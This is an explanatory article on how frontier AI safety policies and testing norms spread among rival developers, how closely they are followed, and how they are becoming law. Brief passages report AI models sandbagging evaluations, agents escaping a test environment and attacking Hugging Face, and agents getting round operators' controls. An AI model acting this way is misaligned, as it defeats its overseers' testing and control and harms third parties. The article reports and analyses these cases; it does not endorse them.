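# How AI safety norms spread between rival developers and why some outlast the conditions that produced them

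## What is a shared safety norm, and when have its original conditions lapsed?

AI safety norms are standards of conduct that companies building advanced artificial intelligence treat as proper for companies like themselves. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing a written safety policy. Most of these norms took shape from 2023 onwards as voluntary practices at firms that compete for the same customers, staff and chips. The technology, market and politics of AI have since changed so much that developers now follow some of these practices in circumstances quite unlike those that prompted them. Political science, sociology and social psychology have long studied why some practices survive such changes and others don't, and most of the terms used to discuss the question come from those fields.

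### The organisations involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. That limit moves, so any fixed list of frontier models soon goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, therefore uses a rolling definition. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they fund it and fill its board. Any consensus the Forum reports is therefore the industry's description of itself. Much of the Forum's work is writing down common practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists work from an explanation of red teaming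 (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) in October 2023 to a paper on AI agents and biological tools in July 2026.

METR, a research non-profit outside the AI companies, tests their models. Its *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on developers for access to many of the models and has advised developers on their safety policies.

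Governments have testing institutes too. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American institute, which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Policies, thresholds and evaluations

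A frontier safety policy is a developer's published protocol for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any that the tests find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

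A developer starts by working out how its model could lead to a catastrophe. With biological weapons, for example, the model might give someone with a little scientific training enough help to make a pathogen that was previously beyond them. The developer then writes down the level of ability that would make this possible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

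A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. (The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls these tests "frontier capability assessments.") According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions.

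The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a second threshold for models that have crossed the first. It determines whether the developer may release the model, or continue training it, once safeguards are in place. The result is a set of if-then promises, which suit dangers that have not yet appeared because a company can decide how to respond before it knows whether it will need to.

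Tying safeguards to capability is a compromise between using a simpler measure, such as the computing power that went into training, and one closer to what developers worry about, such as the probability of a disaster. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability is more directly linked to the hazard than computing power is and is currently easier to measure than risk, but it can miss how people will use the system after release. An unchanged threshold can therefore come to represent a different level of risk.

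### A norm compared with a habit, a policy and a law

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report that scholars broadly agree on what a norm is: a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They were writing about states, but the definition can reasonably be extended to companies. The word "appropriate" matters most because, in their account, norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness", a shared judgement that good members of the group do this and bad ones don't. The standard also depends on the actor's identity, so nobody expects a student training a small model on a laptop to commission a bioweapons evaluation.

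If a developer tests its models before release only because its engineers always have, testing is a habit. When the engineers skip the tests, nobody objects or feels a need to explain. Testing becomes a norm when skipping it draws disapproval from people whose judgement the developer recognises.

A written policy differs from a shared norm. A company can adopt a policy that no rival expects of it, and can later amend it. It can also feel bound to test its models without a written policy. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared specify when evaluations take place. The other three, from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, do not, but this does not show that these companies feel free to release untested models.

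A law binds developers whether or not they think the conduct it requires is right. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their thresholds, so the state can enforce what began as a voluntary promise. Federal testing remains voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not create compulsory licensing. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The White House finalised its voluntary framework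 in August but had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether anyone is following it.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for expressions of disapproval, praise and, above all, justification. Their example is the American government's explanation of why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against land mines. The same test works for AI. If a developer released a frontier model untested and then published its reasons, it would be breaking with the practice of testing, but its decision to justify the release would be evidence of the norm.

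A shared safety norm is distinct from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the two are easy to confuse. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without involvement from the Chinese companies that made them, so these evaluations are not evidence that either company accepts a duty to test.

A frontier safety policy is a bundle of norms, which sociologists would call an institution. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating such bundles as single norms. The norms in a policy can change at different rates, so a developer may rewrite its promise to pause but keep its promise to test.

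### Spreading, sticking and outlasting

Twelve published policies show that a practice has spread, but not that anyone would find it hard to give up. The sociologists Jeannette Colyvas and Stefan Jonsson, in *Ubiquity and Legitimacy* (2011), distinguish diffusion, which concerns what spreads, from institutionalisation, which concerns what lasts. Either can happen without the other. A management fad can spread through a whole industry and then vanish, while a practice that one firm considers beyond question may be unknown at other firms.

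Institutionalisation is the process by which a practice becomes taken for granted and no longer needs to be argued for. Finnemore and Sikkink place a similar condition, internalisation, at the end of a norm's life cycle, when people have stopped debating the norm, as few now debate whether women should vote. Pre-release testing has not reached that stage. Trump's order and the Gottheimer bill differ over whether the government may insist on seeing a model before release. They seem to agree that it should have the chance to see one, so one part of the practice may be settling while another is still in dispute.

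A practice persists, as the term is used here, only if it continues after the reason for it has gone. A test that everyone runs and that still catches what it was designed to catch does not meet this condition. A practice can outlast its reason without being taken for granted, for example because a statute requires it or because nobody has got round to abolishing it.

### What it means for conditions to lapse

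Social psychologists have a more precise way to describe a norm whose reason has gone. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif defined a norm's arbitrariness as the difference between the conditions under which it formed and the conditions that prevail now. They exclude the norm's own past form from the present conditions, because otherwise "we have always done it" would count as a current reason for doing it. A norm with zero arbitrariness is what they call the natural norm, the one a group would arrive at today if no older members passed anything down.

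A norm that is arbitrary in this sense may still be sensible, and it may either die out or persist. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army spoke to officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The war brought in many civilians who had no such custom at home and had better chances of becoming officers themselves, and within about a year only a few old-timers still used the third person. By contrast, English still uses spellings that Norman-French scribes imposed from their own conventions, though no one starting afresh would choose them.

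By this definition, conditions can change enormously without making a norm arbitrary, provided that a newcomer facing today's conditions would settle on the same norm. Models are far more capable than they were in 2023, but the case for testing before release has not lapsed if a company founded tomorrow, with no knowledge of its rivals' habits, would still decide to test. MacNeil and Sherif had volunteers estimate how far a point of light moved in a dark room. Groups left to themselves supplied the natural norm, so the gap between it and another group's norm could be measured in inches. AI has no comparable group, because every frontier developer has read the others' policies, so its natural norm can only be conjectured.

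It helps to say which conditions have changed.

- **Technical lapse**: the technology no longer behaves as the practice presupposes. Evaluations assume that a model under test shows what it can do, and METR has assembled a dataset of behaviour that breaks this assumption, including sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.
- **Competitive lapse**: rivals no longer act as the practice presupposes. A developer that fixed its acceptable level of risk when others were equally strict may find itself held back once they release models with weaker safeguards.
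- **Political lapse**: governments withdraw the support or the rationale they once gave. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute.

The technical kind has drawn the most attention lately; the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. The competitive kind is subtler because developers can write their response to it into the norm itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to set the baseline for risk. A static baseline stays at a historical standard. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A marginal baseline measures what the new model adds to the risk already present. This keeps a careful developer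 from being disadvantaged when others are careless, but each developer can reason that its own model adds little to the risk from models its rivals have released, and the total risk climbs. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between the baselines as unresolved. In MacNeil and Sherif's terms, a static baseline grows more arbitrary because it stays fixed, while a marginal baseline stays current because its standard moves.

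### Whether persistence is a good thing

An outdated norm can waste effort, as when a team keeps running an evaluation that no longer distinguishes between models. It can also do harm by giving false comfort. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models learn widely distributed tests and overfit to them, so the company keeps the questions in its new chemistry benchmark private. A developer that still trusted an old public test would be following the norm but learning very little from it.

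But dangers and political moods can return. A year after the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, the president was asking agencies to arrange early access to frontier models. In October 2026 the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls. The practices draw partly on the institute's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If the institute had stopped testing in 2025, it would have had less experience to draw on. Whether a surviving norm should be kept depends on the case, and its defenders are poor judges because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, people don't see the norms they promote as bad.

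### What would count as evidence

The same institute's history shows why stated reasons are an unreliable guide. The U.S. Department of Commerce emphasized innovation when it announced the name change in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. But the testing continued. In slides from the same month, NIST (2025) presented CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing. An interagency testing taskforce created under the first name was still expanding as of May 2026, according to NIST's updated notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Scale's chemistry benchmark, released under the third name, came from a partnership announced under the first in February 2025.

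At least one of the original reasons for this practice never lapsed, so the evidence is too weak to say that the practice outlived its rationale. The taskforce had "national security" in its title from the start, and Lutnick kept national security among the institute's purposes when he renamed it. Officials changed which reason they put first. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a reason still applies because an organisation still states it, since organisations can repeat their founding purpose long after it has ceased to apply.

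Showing convincingly that a norm has outlasted its original conditions takes several kinds of evidence. Documents from the time of adoption should show what the practice was for, and evidence beyond the participants' own statements should show that this reason no longer holds. Developers must also still be doing the work, such as running tests and delaying releases, because a policy can stay on a website after the work has stopped. Finally, no new reason should be strong enough to sustain the practice alone. If California now compels a developer to follow its own framework, for example, continued testing may be weak evidence of a norm. Better evidence would be how people react when the developer stops doing something the law does not require, and whether the developer thinks it owes them an explanation.

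## How did one proposal become policy at twelve rival companies, and how closely is it followed?

The idea of a frontier safety policy came from outside the companies that now publish one. METR introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first example that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

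At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of the same kind by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more have signed since. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Nine more companies published policies after Seoul: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That brought METR's count to twelve by December 2025. The summit's deadline probably sped up some of these policies, though not necessarily all nine. Signing did not guarantee a policy, as at least eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline.

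### What each company kept, renamed or left out

Almost every company gave the document a new name, and several renamed its parts, but the mechanism is much the same. Anthropic pairs Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds.

OpenAI split the threshold in two. According to METR's excerpts from the second version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

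Microsoft uses a four-step scale from low to critical. Its medium level for weapons covers a model that gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. OpenAI had earlier rated its o1-preview model "medium" because it could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. The two companies were close partners, so Microsoft may have borrowed from OpenAI, though two teams thinking about the same danger could also have reached similar definitions separately.

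Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified. On a literal reading, a model that gives no more help than a rival's existing one would not reach the threshold.

The lists of dangers differ more than the mechanisms do. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, leave out automated AI research. Magic, which builds coding models, includes autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running.

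Cohere's framework addresses a different set of harms: malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. These are serious, but a company selling AI to businesses would have to manage them anyway. NVIDIA's framework lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons. METR notes that both companies emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing solely on catastrophe. Cohere's inclusion among the twelve is better evidence that companies had come to expect such a document than that they agreed about the danger.

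Some companies adopted policies but postponed the difficult parts. Magic published its policy first and committed to developing detailed evaluations before it deployed frontier coding models. xAI's framework outlines quantitative thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

Two companies can also set different thresholds for the same danger. G42's biological threshold concerns someone with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model adds to the expected harm at severe scale from actors with low to medium resources, compared with a baseline without generative AI. One model could cross G42's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's, in which case the companies would treat it quite differently while both following their own policies.

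### Which promises are universal

METR divided the policies into nine elements and recorded which companies had included each one. It counted an element even if the company had worded it weakly.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
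| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The elements found in every policy are mostly general and easy to adopt. For accountability, METR looks for an intention to set up internal and outside oversight, and for updating, an intention to revise the policy from time to time. A company can satisfy either with a paragraph. Deployment safeguards take more work, but they include access controls and measures against misuse that any company selling a model to the public would want.

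The elements lower in the table could require a company to give up a product or a training run. The rarest is full elicitation, which means testing a model thoroughly enough not to underestimate what it can do. Testers have to work hard to reveal how dangerous their own employer's model is. Without that effort, a low score is weak reassurance because it may only reflect inadequate testing.

Security for model weights fits this pattern less well. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Protecting them against skilled attackers is expensive, yet eleven of the twelve policies include it. The weights are also among the most valuable things a developer owns, so the company has a commercial reason to guard them even if it isn't concerned about catastrophe. Companies seem most willing to promise measures that cost little or already serve their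 commercial interests.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements in their policies. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. Half the policies therefore include even the demanding promises. How close a company is to the technical frontier does not explain the split very well. G42 has all nine elements, while xAI, which competes directly with the largest developers, lacks three.

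Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI all signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. By METR's reading, none of the four included that condition for halting development in its own policy.

These counts describe the policies as of December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its promise to pause, so the count of eight policies that provide for halting development may be out of date.

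### How the policies score against older industries

Counting elements cannot separate a precise promise from a vague one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to measure that difference in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and treats them, and who inside the company is responsible for the decisions. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

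Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's policy includes all nine of METR's elements, so a policy can cover every element and still fall far short of a full score.

The study's most useful figure is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score. Every commitment counted in it comes from a policy that some competitor has already published, so a company that calls one impractical has to explain why a rival could include it in a policy. However, no company has shown that it could carry out all these commitments at once.

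The gap between ordinary and best practice is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the ceiling 75%. It is narrowest in risk analysis, at 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still in development. If so, companies have less excuse for the governance gap. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.

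The policies share other weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving conditions that anyone could check. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed, because their policies mainly cover predefined categories.

The most demanding promises are often loosely worded. Most companies say they "may consider" a major step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", without making clear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or backed down.

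The percentages depend on the benchmark's criteria and weights, which other experts might have chosen differently. The benchmark follows an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 18% measures distance from a demanding ideal, and it doesn't mean that a company carries out 18% of what it should. The comparisons between companies are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, and METR's count, which used a different method, also puts Cohere at the bottom.

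### What is known about compliance

Both comparisons cover only documents, and as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. There is much less evidence about how closely companies follow their policies, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

The largest dispute concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, the California Attorney General's Office filed a lawsuit over the episode, which it announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the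 models. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General, though California accuses the company of stonewalling in its complaint.

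No court has ruled on these allegations. "Internal policies" may also mean ordinary security rules rather than the published Preparedness Framework, which would make the suit weaker evidence about how frontier safety policies work. But the complaint places the events during testing, before any release, so a policy that only governs the decision to deploy would not have caught them. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also observes that, across the industry, risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

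In a second case, OpenAI has partly kept a promise. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator TheZvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's own description supports the criticism, since it offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

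Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

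OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. TheZvi thinks the claim about the accord is plausible and hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access. OpenAI may have kept its commitments under the accord but broken Altman's pledge.

Some evidence points the other way. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such delays cost money, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed them in an essay urging Congress to regulate the industry, so the disclosure served his argument. *AI leaders beg* does not say whether the company's policy required either delay.

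### From voluntary policy to law

Legislators have mostly taken the companies' document as their starting point. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR quotes one criterion, which requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

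This makes some of the demanding elements compulsory for signatories. A company whose policy has no capability thresholds, like Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA in December 2025, would have to add them if it signed the code for such a model. Because the policy must always include a level the model has not reached, a signatory also has to keep writing new thresholds as its models improve.

California's Senate Bill 53 has instead required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of revenue.

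The size of the fine may matter less than the incentive it creates. If the state punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. The loose wording that Stelling and colleagues found in so many policies then becomes legally useful, and a careful legal department might want more of it. The suit against OpenAI adds to the pressure. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than any frontier safety policy, and the state argues in part that the company's public assurances were misleading. A detailed assurance carries more legal risk than a vague one under that kind of law too.

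Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026, and on 18 November he published the remedies that the state's advisers recommended. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the advisers want the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards. They also want independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and authority for the state to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. These are still proposals, but California has already passed two laws that would help to carry them out. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems independently, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

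New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a legal survey from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. These audits could help fill the gap in the evidence, because someone outside the company would have to check its conduct against the law regularly. Several bills in Congress would impose similar duties nationally, but none has become law.

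Some of the pressure for legislation comes from the companies. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would require the largest developers to have safety plans, test for serious risks and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so although it is stricter than current federal rules, it may in some respects be more lenient than the rules states are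 developing.

Amodei's stated reason is that voluntary promises can't bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". According to Ya Libnan, Amodei also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but makers of many small, customised models can't. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this objection by using revenue and spending thresholds to exempt small companies. Safety advocates reply that small models anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too,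 a concern the thresholds don't resolve.

### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed on 29 September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI) on 3 December to set deadlines for implementing it. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

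The accord concentrates on governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. If the signatories meet these deadlines, several companies that scored zero on audit in 2025 might have some progress to show. The auditors will probably have a lot of freedom to decide what to check, because the companies are still working out the controls. As of early December none of the deadlines had passed, so it is too soon to say whether the signatories have kept the accord.

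Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety policies, were not at the meeting, and neither were Cohere, G42, Magic or Naver. The accord covers a different group of companies from the one that signed in Seoul.

### Whether the Standards Authority for Frontier AI exists yet

The most ambitious attempt to turn separate policies into one standard is still a plan. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI voiced support within a day.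 Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

The government then stepped back from the plan. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 李 (2026) says that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it became further involved.

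On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working on such a body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the name is tentative and the body's enforcement powers are still undefined.

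The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The best-sourced accounts all describe it as a plan, and OpenAI's public statement confirms only that work was under way. Ya Libnan's 2 December reprint reviews what the companies had done since September. It lists the accord, finds no new laws or real enforcement, and mentions no new standards body. One article's omission is weak evidence, but such a review would probably have mentioned a launch by three of the largest developers.

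If it opens, the authority would address several weaknesses in the present policies. The working group wants it to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its functions, according to 李, would also include specifying how laboratories should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily. A shared interpretation would make it much harder for each company to decide for itself what "as appropriate" means.

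The working group does not expect Meta, or many developers of openly available models, to be part of the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the government's testing institute, which some members think lacks the resources. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers who had no part in writing them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

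## Why do competitors copy one another's safety practices?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies that compete for the same customers and engineers had published similar frontier safety policies. Sociologists use the word "isomorphism" for this tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike. It can happen without copying, because firms facing the same technical problem may each arrive at the same answer, or competition may drive out the firms that chose badly and leave similar ones. Neither explanation fits frontier safety policies very well. Cohere published one even though its list of dangers has little in common with OpenAI's, and no AI developer seems to have gone out of business for lack of one.

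### Pressure, imitation and training

In *The iron cage revisited: institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the state and the professions have replaced the market as the main force making organisations similar. Managers who act rationally to change their organisations, they say, end up making them more alike.

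DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on. A government can threaten penalties, and a large customer can refuse to buy from suppliers without a particular certificate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, they copy organisations they regard as successful. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, because people with similar training bring similar ideas of proper conduct to the firms that hire them.

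All three could apply to AI. The Seoul summit set a deadline, nobody knows how to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and many safety researchers have passed through the same few organisations.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review the research that followed. They cite Heugens and Lander, who pooled earlier results and found that all three pressures made organisations more alike. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson say the evidence for the theory is difficult to judge, because researchers disagree about what has to become similar. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism among British public bodies when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice.

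AI policies show a similar split. All twelve companies have published a policy, as developers are expected to, but only nine include capability thresholds, and G42 and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for the same danger.

### How a norm tips

DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations converge but say less about where new practices come from. Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong ideas about proper conduct try to persuade others, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform. They name a problem and frame it to connect with what people already believe. Their motives are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. METR fits this description reasonably well, since it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy and does not develop frontier models itself.

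Once enough important actors have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which adopters praise those who conform and criticise those who don't. Latecomers join to gain legitimacy, to belong, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, called internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and professional training and stop arguing about it.

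Women's suffrage is their main example. Only twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from a domestic movement. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries that faced no such pressure at home.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of the states in the system have accepted it. Some states, which they call "critical," matter more than others. A state can be critical because the norm would fail in its purpose without it, as a ban on land mines might without the countries that make them, or because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Support need not be unanimous, since the land mine ban spread even though the United States refused to sign. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had yet explained why tipping happens or how to predict it, so the one-third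 figure describes past cases and has no theory behind it.

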